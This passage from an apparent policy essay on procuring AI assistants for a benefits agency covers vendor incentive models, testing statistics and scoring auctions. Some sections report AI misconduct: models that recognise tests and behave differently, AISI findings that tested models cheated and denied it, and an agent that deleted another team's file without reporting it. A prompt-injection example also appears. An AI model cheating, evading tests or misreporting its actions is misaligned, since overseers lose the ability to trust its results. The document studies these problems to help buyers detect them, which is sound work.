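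Evidence is useful only to a buyer that can act on it, and lock-in limits the buyer's ability to act. In the model, switching costs s divide the buyer's recourse by 1 + s, so at s = 9 the buyer can recover a tenth of what it could if switching were free. A locked-in buyer therefore monitors less, so there is less evidence and the vendor mitigates less. Lock-in makes box-ticking worse but isn't necessary for it. A vendor that faces weak penalties and can limit outside checks may box-tick with only moderate lock-in.

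Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with a floor of 0.2, a 60% probability of harm without mitigation, and every other cost and sensitivity set to 1. With these numbers, the best mitigation for society is 0.6, which eliminates the harm.

| Setting | Switching cost s | Audit exposure Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
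| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor's auditability is 0.2 in all three settings, so a buyer that looked only at the required documents could not tell the vendors apart, even though one leaves a 37% chance of harm and another leaves none.

Burnat and Davidson do not count the floor among their policy levers, though they show that raising it increases mitigation. In their example, a floor of about 0.92 would by itself bring the vendor's mitigation to 0.6. But that much auditability would cost 0.42 in the model's units and remove only 0.37 of harm. A modest rise might be worthwhile. This floor is for access that lets others find problems, so a longer policy document that reveals nothing would not raise p.

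### Four ways to raise the vendor's stake

Burnat and Davidson compare audit rights, portability, incident reporting and liability tied to outcomes.

Audit rights raise Δ. In the example, an audit exposure of 0.42 is enough for full mitigation at any level of lock-in, so the table's last row would be the same even if switching stayed expensive. For full mitigation, the vendor must expect a 60% chance that a harm leads to the full penalty, and the floor alone provides about 18%. The audit has to be independent to raise Δ. Under the EU's AI Act, many vendors of high-risk systems can assess themselves, which in the model adds only to t. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, which raises Δ. Burnat and Davidson warn that a ceremonial audit adds almost nothing to Δ, and New York's hiring audits show how easily audits can become ceremonial.

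Portability, meaning the ability to take data and work elsewhere, lowers s. Its effect is limited because it works only through the buyer's monitoring. Even with free switching (s = 0), mitigation in the example reaches only about 0.39. The effect also depends on how much of the harm the buyer bears. In the model, a buyer that bears a tenth of the harm and can switch freely monitors exactly as little as one that bears all of it with s = 9. This is a serious problem in benefits decisions, where much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the claimant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pattern for organisations that deploy AI agents. They check less as their share of the damage falls, and their checking approaches zero as that share does.

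Switching AI providers is also hard. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, it can mean retraining and re-evaluating models, rebuilding workflows and retraining staff. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) suggests that public buyers require documented interfaces, exportable logs and credible exit arrangements, and warns that portability is "largely formal" without compatible formats or affordable transfer. It adds that competing products may all depend on the same underlying model. A fault in that model may therefore remain after an agency switches vendors.

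The EU Data Act helps a little by obliging cloud and other data-processing providers to remove obstacles to switching, but *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026) observes that the buyer still has to find out whether a given service can be replaced in practice. A benefits agency could test this by exporting a month of claims and running them through a rival's system before it needs to switch.

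Incident reporting gives the regulator a source of evidence besides the vendor's own records. The model multiplies the penalty attached to a report by the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, so a reporting duty that catches one incident in ten adds very little. New York's complaint hotline, which was barely reachable, would add almost nothing.

Outcome-linked liability makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, whether or not anyone has evidence about its conduct. The vendor can't reduce that liability by keeping auditors out, but it also has no reason to raise t above the floor. Burnat and Davidson call this a benchmark and do not claim that any current law provides it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer because it covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. For wrongful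 refusals, someone must first discover that the refusals were wrong.

Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever. Their equations support ranking audit rights above portability, but not above reporting or liability. Audit rights, reporting and liability each add a term to the vendor's exposure, and terms of the same size produce the same mitigation. The practical difference is the cost of creating that exposure, but their welfare calculation leaves out the cost of running the policy. The Pentagon's difficulties with outside certification suggest that this cost can determine which lever is best.

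### If the buyer looks past the floor

Burnat and Davidson say the example's numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Doubling the penalty lowers the audit exposure needed for full mitigation from 0.42 to 0.12, and if the penalty is 3.3 times as large, the vendor mitigates fully without any audit. The case for audits in this model therefore depends on penalties being low compared with the cost of mitigation. That is plausible for government contracts, since a penalty of several times the price may scare bidders away, but the model doesn't establish it.

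No one yet has data to test the model. Burnat and Davidson predict that as lock-in deepens, formal compliance will hold steady while outcomes get worse. They suggest studying what happens when a sector changes its procurement floor or when buyers switch providers, and they warn that differences in underlying risk between sectors could confound the results. The completed forms and published audits described earlier fit the model, but neither measured how much mitigation vendors had done.

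The model also has a single vendor, and competition could make things worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without credible audits, responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones make similar claims for less. In the invented tender, a vendor that does the mitigation has to bid about $1m more than one that only describes it, and if the two descriptions look alike, the agency will pick the cheaper bid. Repeated dealings could have the opposite effect, because a vendor that cares about its reputation has more to lose. Burnat and Davidson leave both competition and repeated dealings to later work.

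The model's most important assumption for procurement is that the buyer applies a floor. The buyer observes both auditability and mitigation before deciding, but adopts on auditability alone. This fairly describes a registry that checks whether a form is complete, or a certificate that a vendor either has or lacks. In a scored tender, however, an agency can also give points for quality when it awards the contract. Burnat and Davidson's assumption rules out any reward for mitigation at that stage, so they can't show that such a reward would fail.

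Suppose instead that the buyer acts on what it observes and refuses any system with mitigation below 0.6. In the example, the vendor's costs and expected penalties under high lock-in total about 0.12. Meeting the new requirement would cost it 0.20, and it would expect no penalties because no harm would remain. Any vendor that values the contract at more than 0.20 would comply. Harm would fall from 0.37 to zero without an auditor, extra fines or easier switching.

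A softer version lets the vendor's chance of winning rise with its mitigation. If the contract is worth 1 in the model's units, each extra 0.10 of mitigation has to raise that chance by about 4.2 percentage points for the vendor to mitigate up to 0.6. If the contract is worth half as much, the increase has to be 8.4 points.

However, real buyers don't observe mitigation directly, and a scoring rule that rewards claims will produce better claims, much as the bonus in the earlier example produced a better test score. If the buyer's measure captures only half of any real change in mitigation, the points have to be worth twice as much to have the same effect. If it captures none, the vendor in the example goes back to 0.23.

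## Measuring whether a mitigation works

A buyer can reward mitigation only to the extent that it can measure the effect. From weakest to strongest, the evidence is documents, process certificates, test results, attempts by skilled testers to break a safeguard, and records of what went wrong in real use. Stronger evidence usually costs more or arrives later, and a vendor can meet a requirement for any of these kinds of evidence without lowering the risk.

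### Documents and certificates

A buyer can read a policy or a completed form in a few hours and later hold the vendor to what it promises. But a vendor can meet a request for these documents just by writing well, and AI has made that easy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can produce safety documents that look coherent without any person understanding the system behind them. They devised tests for people who rely on such documents, which include explaining the safety argument in their own words or predicting what would change if one piece of evidence proved weak. An agency could put the same questions to a vendor's engineers. The researchers haven't tried the tests yet, so it is unclear how well they work.

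A process certificate means an assessor has checked the vendor's procedures. Even Vendor A could probably earn one for human review, because its reviewers sign off on every refusal. Certification can also be expensive, as the Pentagon's contractors complained.

Older industries ran into a similar problem. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally meant following specific product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules didn't encourage firms to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

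### Tests and attacks

To test the assistant, the agency gives it claims with known right answers and counts the mistakes. This is direct evidence of what the system does. Most of the work is in preparing the cases, since someone has to determine the right answers. Using past decisions takes less work, but they include caseworkers' mistakes.

A vendor can raise its system's score by training it on cases like the agency's, as the previous section described. The system may also find answers during a test that it wouldn't have in real use. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this solution contamination. This would happen in a benefits test if the file that the assistant reads still contained the caseworker's final decision. The assistant could then score almost perfectly without being able to decide a new claim.

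In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a safeguard fail. A tester might upload a letter containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim, which is known as prompt injection. In the benefits example, where the main worry is wrongful refusal, testers could also look for honest claims that the assistant turns down.

Large contests give some idea of the cost of testing. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan 2025). The prizes came to $171,800, or about $7,800 per model, excluding staff costs. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An agency testing a single product couldn't spread the fixed costs across many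 models.

A vendor can pass a red-teaming exercise by hiring weak testers or giving them little time. It can also block the attacks the testers found without fixing the underlying weakness. A report of "no successful attacks" therefore means little unless the buyer knows who tried, for how long and with what access.

### Incidents in use

A wrongful refusal of a real claimant is the strongest evidence that a mitigation has failed, but counts of such incidents are hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from public forums. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe (irreversible or critical harm) and 40.7% negligible. The reports can't be turned into a failure rate because they are unverified and nobody knows how many uses went well.

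A vendor can lower its incident count by making incidents hard to report or defining them narrowly. Logs held by the buyer are harder to manipulate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a record kept by the evaluation group METR, contains no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence well would probably not be on the list.

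The benefits agency can reopen a random sample of refusals each month, rather than wait for complaints, and have an experienced caseworker decide them again without seeing the first decision. If each review takes half an hour at $60 an hour, 300 cases cost $9,000 a month. The vendor can't improve the results of these reviews by discouraging appeals.

### Counting rare failures

The more serious a mistake is, the rarer it has to be, and rare mistakes take a lot of testing to rule out. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of claims, and that the test claims are independent of one another. The chance of a clean run through n claims is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could still be after a clean run, the agency looks for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

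(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the agency needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passes is safe also depends on what the agency had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%. If one trial fails, the agency needs about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same bound.

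| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free claims needed | Cost at $30 a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $900,000 |

The test in the last row costs nearly as much as the $1m mitigation. The claims also have to be independent. If the agency writes 30 versions of each of 100 claims, it has far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because an assistant that misreads one version will probably misread the others.

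No agency could check the 20% and 5% in the $10m example this way, because each contract counts as a single trial. An agency would need 14 contracts in a row without a serious failure to rule out a 20% chance of one, and 59 to rule out a 5% chance. So it has to measure something more frequent, such as individual wrongful refusals, and infer the risk of a wave of them from that.

The agency can save money by testing the assistant and its reviewers separately. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1 in 50 eligible claims and the reviewers catch 95% of those refusals, then 1 eligible claim in 1,000 ends in a wrongful refusal. The agency can roughly estimate each rate from several hundred cases. But it has to measure the catch rate on the assistant's own mistakes, because planting obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The face recognition study described earlier shows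 the danger, since its reviewers got worse at spotting errors as the software made fewer of them. Barrett and colleagues left a similar objection unanswered in their example, where several controls would be enough together only if no single cause could defeat them all.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the company's safety tests of AI models, reports that attackers in a November 2026 contest broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. By the same arithmetic, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. A skilled attacker's success rate is presumably higher than the 0.3% average, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

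Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for general-purpose systems, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. This objection is weaker for a benefits assistant, since the agency knows what kinds of claim it pays. Navaie also argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, and this does apply to a benefits assistant. An agency should therefore ask to see the failures, since three wrong refusals that all involve widowed claimants, for example, need a different response from three unrelated errors.

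### Getting it right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a system is consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. The same five could solve every family when given several tries, so they lacked reliability.

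Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, the best it can do, from its floor, what it does every time. Suppose an assistant decides 97% of claims correctly and each claimant needs a new decision every month. If the mistakes fall at random, about 31% of claimants will get at least one wrong decision within a year. If the assistant always misjudges the same 3% of people, they will each get twelve wrong decisions a year and everyone else will get none. Both assistants score 97%, but the agency would fix them in very different ways. It can distinguish them by running the same claims several times with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents.

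The 86% is a poor guide to error rates in ordinary work, because every family of questions began with one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The exam is therefore deliberately harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on it over six months. A more useful result for the benefits agency is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Claimants send photographed payslips and scanned letters, so a test on neatly typed claims would probably overstate the assistant's accuracy.

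### Other settings and later versions

A test result can be accurate overall and still not apply to some of the people the agency serves. Suppose 1% of claims come from seasonal workers, whose income is hard to assess. A random test of 3,000 claims would include about 30 of theirs, and even if none failed, the agency could rule out only a failure rate above about 10% for that group. If the agency worries about seasonal workers, it has to deliberately test more of their claims. A vendor that chooses the test can leave the hard claims out.

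The buyer also has to know which model version it tested. A vendor that builds on another company's model can switch models without changing anything that a claimant sees. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026. On Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat, Hydrogen scored 18.6% and Neon 8.0%. A vendor that moved from Neon to Hydrogen would more than double that rate, but its old test report would still describe the system running on Neon.

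AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists other changes that can call for a new test, including some that the vendor doesn't make. Outsiders may release new software that lets a model do more, or discover a new way round its safeguards. In Barrett and colleagues' example, an AI coding agent has permission to add code to a company's products. If the company moves to a new version of the model, the agent loses that permission until someone revalidates the agent.

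With monthly updates, a full retest of 3,000 claims at $30 each after every update would cost about $1.1m a year, more than half of the $2m left over in the benefits example. A test of 300 claims would cost a tenth as much and still catch a large deterioration. Freezing the version would avoid the expense but hold back security fixes. A sensible compromise is a small test for every update and a full one when the vendor changes the underlying model. The agency needs fresh claims each time, or the vendor can tune the product to the old ones.

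### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update, with a delay of several months that made the change harder to detect. People planned both deceptions, but an AI system can learn to fool a tester without anyone intending it. In one experiment, a simulated robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object without actually grasping it.

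Kovařík and colleagues describe a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The company starts with a 50% estimate that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant would misbehave in a fixed 1% of cases, passing all 1,000 tests lowers that estimate to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise a test, it will pass all 1,000, and the estimate stays at 50%.

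The same numbers give an intermediate result for an assistant that plans ahead but can't distinguish tests from real use. If it wants to produce as much insecure code as possible, its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 cases, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A clean run then lowers the company's estimate from 50% to about 27%. An assistant that passed would write about 10 insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses, compared with 100 at the 1% rate. Making tests hard to recognise therefore helps even against a system that is trying to beat them.

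The benefits agency could do this by mixing test claims in with real ones, as Vendor B does to check its reviewers. The invented claimants would need believable records, which takes some work. Hiding the tests this way would also make it harder for a vendor to cheat by programming its product to spot them, as Volkswagen did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. A second AI system read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged violations. This monitor may miss some, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

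Human checkers can miss cheating too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. An agency could do something similar by leaving an old decision in a folder that the assistant has instructions not to open, then checking the log to see whether the assistant opened it.

### What independent testers can do

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, shows how much an outside tester can reveal about the model underneath a product. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent took a forbidden or self-defeating shortcut on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting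 it.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, the gap between Astra and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, probably means little, but a gap of 62 percentage points is useful to any buyer. Switching to a model that cheats less is real mitigation, unlike writing a better policy, and it may cost the vendor little. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

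But the rankings change with the hazard. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For an assistant that reads documents from strangers, a prompt injection test matters more than one about shared storage. An agency that asked vendors only for a "safety score" would let them choose the most flattering test.

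Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The poor result of Nvidia's Nemotron model suggests that the partnership didn't lead to favorable scoring, though one result can't settle that. Outside checks of this kind are scarce even in research. In a pilot review, Navaie found that none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small, and one person did the coding.

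Gray Swan tests models, while an agency buys a product with its own instructions, data and reviewers. An agency can sensibly require a minimum model score, but only a test of the whole product shows whether eligible claimants get paid.

AISI's current guidance on safeguards, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, is better suited to testing a product. It sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies why the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI also offers developers a template of questions to work through.

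AISI wrote the method for developers trying to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model, but the same steps apply here. The benefits agency might require that no more than 1 in 1,000 eligible claimants be refused after human review. The vendor would then have to describe how its review works, supply catch rates on the assistant's own errors, commit to monthly samples and explain why these meet the requirement. Vendor A could write the description but would struggle to supply the catch rates, unless it ran an easy test of its own.

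### Safety cases

An agency still needs an argument that connects test results to the harm it cares about. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case has a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds), objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The argument also has to be about outcomes, so "We tested the assistant with the latest methods" would not be enough, because it describes a process.

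AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example in which a developer measures how much effort people need to get round its safeguards, uses this to estimate how much misuse the safeguards deter, and then judges from the estimate whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which step to question.

Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and practitioners mostly think they work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this, and that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. A vendor can also make a weak case look strong by choosing what it covers. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether an argument holds only because its author narrowed the system's boundaries or left out awkward facts.

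Their trial, from August 2026, shows what happens when a customer tries to use a developer's safety case. A team spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to write product code with an agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. The team hoped to reuse it as part of RobotCorp's own safety case.

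RobotCorp could make only limited use of the developer's case. The claim covered use inside Google, where Google's own staff and controls oversaw the model, and RobotCorp would be buying the model without them. The threshold for harm was also far too high. The case ruled out "severe harm", which an earlier review took to mean more than $1bn, while RobotCorp wanted losses from faulty code to stay below $10m. The claim could be true and RobotCorp could still lose $500m. Some objections from Google DeepMind's researchers and the outside reviewers also remained unresolved.

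Instead of approving the agent, the team framed the choice as whether to invest in more controls and evidence before a later decision. This was a role-play with an older model, and the $1bn figure is the reviewers' interpretation, so the details may not carry over to other developers, but the mismatch in scale probably does. A $20m wave of wrongful refusals is a fiftieth of $1bn, so the benefits assistant would pass a case with that threshold whether or not it had the mitigation.

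Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries. Each safety case would state the conditions under which its claim holds, list the known ways the model can fail, and tie test results to a specific version of the model. These safety cases would help vendors that build on someone else's model, but developers have little reason to supply them unless customers insist.

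Governments could require vendors to submit safety cases. Nicolai, in a project for a 2024 course on AI governance, proposed using them in US and UK public procurement without changing the existing frameworks. Before vendors wrote their safety cases, the benefits agency would have to set the scope and the threshold itself, by naming its own claims process and a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. It would also need someone able to challenge the vendor's argument, or a vendor could meet the requirement just by writing well.

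## Scoring safety when bids are compared

Once an agency can measure, even roughly, how often an assistant wrongly refuses eligible claimants, it can use that rate in a tender in two ways. It can set a minimum standard, such as no more than one wrongful refusal per 1,000 eligible claims, and buy from the cheapest vendor that meets it. Or it can score the rate, announcing in advance how much each improvement will count when it compares bids.

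Only the score rewards a vendor for doing more than the minimum. Suppose the benefits contract costs a vendor $9m to run without the mitigation and $10m with it, and the agency takes $1.5m off the price of any bid that includes the mitigation when it compares bids. A $10m bid with the mitigation then counts as $8.5m and beats a $9m bid without it. Any credit above $1m has this effect, and the agency can afford to offer well over $1m because the mitigation saves the public $3m.

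Highway authorities in the United States already buy this way. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) describes "A+B bidding", in which the authority adds to each contractor's price the cost that every day of roadworks imposes on drivers. A faster contractor can therefore win with a higher price. By 2003, 38 states used the method for large projects where time mattered. These states had the advantage that days are easy to count.

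### How a bidder decides what to offer

The economist Yeon-Koo Che published the standard model of such auctions in 1993. The buyer announces a rule that turns quality, q, and price, p, into a score:

score = s(q) − p

Here s(q) is the monetary credit the rule gives for quality q. Each vendor's cost of supplying quality rises with a number θ that only that vendor knows.

Suppose a vendor has to reach a score of t to win. It can then charge p = s(q) − t, and its profit is:

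profit = s(q) − t − cost of q

The target t depends on the rivals, but the vendor subtracts the same t whatever quality it picks. It therefore does best by choosing the quality at which s(q) minus its cost is largest. That choice depends only on the scoring rule and the vendor's own cost, so tougher rivals lower the price without changing the quality.

If the scoring rule is s(q) = 2√q and quality q costs θq, both in millions of dollars, then increasing quality raises the score at a rate of 1/√q and the cost at a rate of θ. The two rates are equal at q = 1/θ².

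| | Vendor with θ = 1 | Vendor with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality offered | 1 | 4 |
| Credit for quality | $2m | $4m |
| Cost | $1m | $2m |
| Highest score it can offer without a loss | 1 | 2 |

The second vendor wins. If it only has to match its rival's best score of 1, it charges $3m, spends $2m and keeps $1m. If the scoring rule reflects exactly how much the buyer values quality, the buyer gets something worth $4m for $3m.

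A floor can do as well as this only by luck. Suppose the buyer sets a floor at quality 1 and takes the lowest price. The rival can't go below $1m, so the winner charges about $1m for quality worth $2m, and the buyer again gains $1m. This works because the floor happens to be the quality that suits the losing vendor best. If the floor were 4, the price would rise to $4m and the buyer would gain nothing, and if it were 0.25, the buyer would gain $0.75m. To pick the right floor, the buyer would have to know the runner-up's costs, in which case it would hardly need a tender. Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer who scores bids by its true values does better than one who sets minimum standards and picks the cheapest bid.

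Safety floors are still useful because, when bids are ranked only by total score, a vendor can make up for terrible safety with a low enough price. An agency that doesn't want to allow this can set a modest floor and score any safety above it.

### Why the buyer's best rule underrewards quality

The winner in the example earns $1m only because its costs are lower than its rival's. Che showed that a buyer who wants to keep more of that money should score quality at less than it is worth.

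If the buyer cuts the credit to 80% of the true value, the low-cost vendor offers quality 2.56 instead of 4. Its rival offers 0.64 and can reach a score of only 0.64. The low-cost vendor wins and charges $1.92m for quality worth $3.2m to the buyer, so the buyer gains $1.28m instead of $1m. The smaller credit hurts the low-cost vendor more because it was offering more quality. This narrows the gap between the two vendors, so the rival puts more pressure on the price.

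The buyer's gain comes out of the vendor's profit, which falls from $1m to $0.64m. Together they gain $1.92m instead of $2m, because the vendor no longer produces some quality that was worth its cost. This looks like a poor trade for safety. A benefits agency bears only part of the harm from a wrongful refusal, so its own valuation of safety may be too low even before it marks that value down for scoring. A government that cares about claimants as well as its budget should score safety at its full value, or close to it.

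A buyer whose scoring rule gives safety less weight than the buyer thinks it deserves also has to follow that rule once the bids are in, even if it then prefers a safer, more expensive offer that scored lower. Asker and Cantillon think public buyers can easily do this, because the call for tenders usually binds them legally.

Many real tenders don't use Che's formula. Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Quasilinearity*, study tenders that rank bids by price divided by quality, as most public procurement in Japan and several US state transport departments do. Under that rule, the quality a vendor offers also depends on its rivals. For example, a vendor's cost might be $1m plus a quarter of the square of its quality, in millions. If its best rival can offer a unit of quality for $2m, the vendor does best by matching that rate with quality 4 for $8m. If the rival can offer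 a unit for $1.5m, the vendor does best with quality 3 for $4.5m. The safety of the system the agency gets therefore depends partly on who else bid. An agency with a target level of safety is better off with a rule that subtracts price from the quality score, as Che's does.

### Vendors that differ in several ways

AI vendors differ in more than overall cost. One may have good software but expensive reviewers, while another has weaker software and cheaper reviewers. The agency may also care about several things, such as wrongful refusals, resistance to prompt injection and how quickly the vendor fixes faults.

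Asker and Cantillon show that a scoring auction can handle this even if the agency doesn't know which vendor is good at what. For any announced rule, each vendor works out its pseudotype, which is the largest difference it can achieve between the total credit for its offer and its cost. In the table above, the pseudotypes are 1 and 2. However complicated a vendor's costs are, its pseudotype alone determines how it bids, provided that the rule simply subtracts price and that vendors' costs are independent of one another.

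They also compare scoring with a "beauty contest", in which the buyer says it cares about things other than price but doesn't say how much. Vendors then have to guess, and some offer too much of one thing and too little of another. In a sealed-bid version where the winner has to match only the second-best offer, the buyer does strictly worse than with an announced score. A tender that lists "a strong commitment to responsible AI" as a criterion without a weight is close to a beauty contest.

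When vendors have several kinds of private cost, the best possible way to buy is very complicated and changes with the number of vendors. In *Procurement when price and quality matter*, Asker and Cantillon (2010) estimate how much a buyer loses by using a simple score instead. Their baseline is an auction that scores bids by the buyer's true values. Across a wide range of simulated cases, the best scoring rule achieves, on average, more than two-thirds of the ideal method's gain over that baseline. Bargaining with vendors one at a time, without returning to an earlier one, often does worse than the baseline. Letting the buyer return to an earlier vendor improves the results greatly, which suggests that the bargaining did poorly because it lacked competition. This is a problem for agencies that add AI tools to existing contracts without a tender.

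### When the winner need not deliver

All of these results assume that the buyer can hold the winner to the quality it offered, an assumption Asker and Cantillon call essential. If the buyer can't, the winner in the example can promise quality 4, deliver 0 and keep the whole $3m.

Its rival can do the same. Once both plan to deliver nothing, either can promise 4 and undercut the other, until the price approaches zero and the buyer receives nothing. The vendor with θ = 0.5 could supply safety at half the cost, but it loses that advantage because promises cost both vendors the same. In the benefits tender, Vendor A and Vendor B would both claim the $1.5m credit, so Vendor A would win on price.

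Economists who study this case mostly advise buyers to compete less hard on price. They worry that the lowest bidder is cheap because its work is bad. Nicola Persico, one of these economists, says in Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned About Quality* that lowest-bid rules invite "fly-by-night operations" that start up with a post-office box and bid for contracts. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent, who opened this line of research in 1995, found that when the problem is severe enough, the buyer should abandon auctions and make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one vendor after another, or in effect choose at random.

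Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose a "lowball lottery auction", which combines an ordinary auction with a lottery. The buyer sets a minimum price, and if several vendors bid it, the buyer draws lots and pays the winner that price. Bids above the minimum compete in the usual way. In their worked example, two vendors have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and vendors with higher costs supply better work. A minimum price of 0.75 gives the buyer an average gain of about 0.37, compared with 0.33 from either an ordinary auction or a pure lottery. The pure lottery gives the highest total gain to buyer and vendors, since the money the buyer saves through competition comes out of the vendors' payment and adds nothing to the total.

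Suppose the benefits tender has three bidders. Careful vendors always do the mitigation, perhaps out of professional pride, and careless ones never do. The agency can't tell them apart. It either takes the lowest price or sets a minimum price of $10m and draws lots.

| Bidders | Lowest price wins: price + expected harm | $10m minimum and a draw: price + expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three careless | $9m + $4m = $13m | $10m + $4m = $14m |
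| Two careless, one careful | $9m + $4m = $13m | $10m + $3m = $13m |
| One careless, two careful | about $10m + $4m = $14m | $10m + $2m = $12m |

The draw helps if most bidders are careful and wastes money if none are. But it doesn't make anyone careful, because the incentive constraint still fails by $1m.

Lopomo and colleagues also sketch a version in which vendors choose how hard to work after they win, and poor work brings a modest fine. In their example, the most conscientious vendor makes full effort at a cost of 1. The least conscientious makes half the effort at a total cost of 0.75, including expected fines, so it can always underbid the other. Paying either vendor more wouldn't change its effort, because the price is settled before it chooses how hard to work. The minimum price only makes the worse vendor less likely to win.

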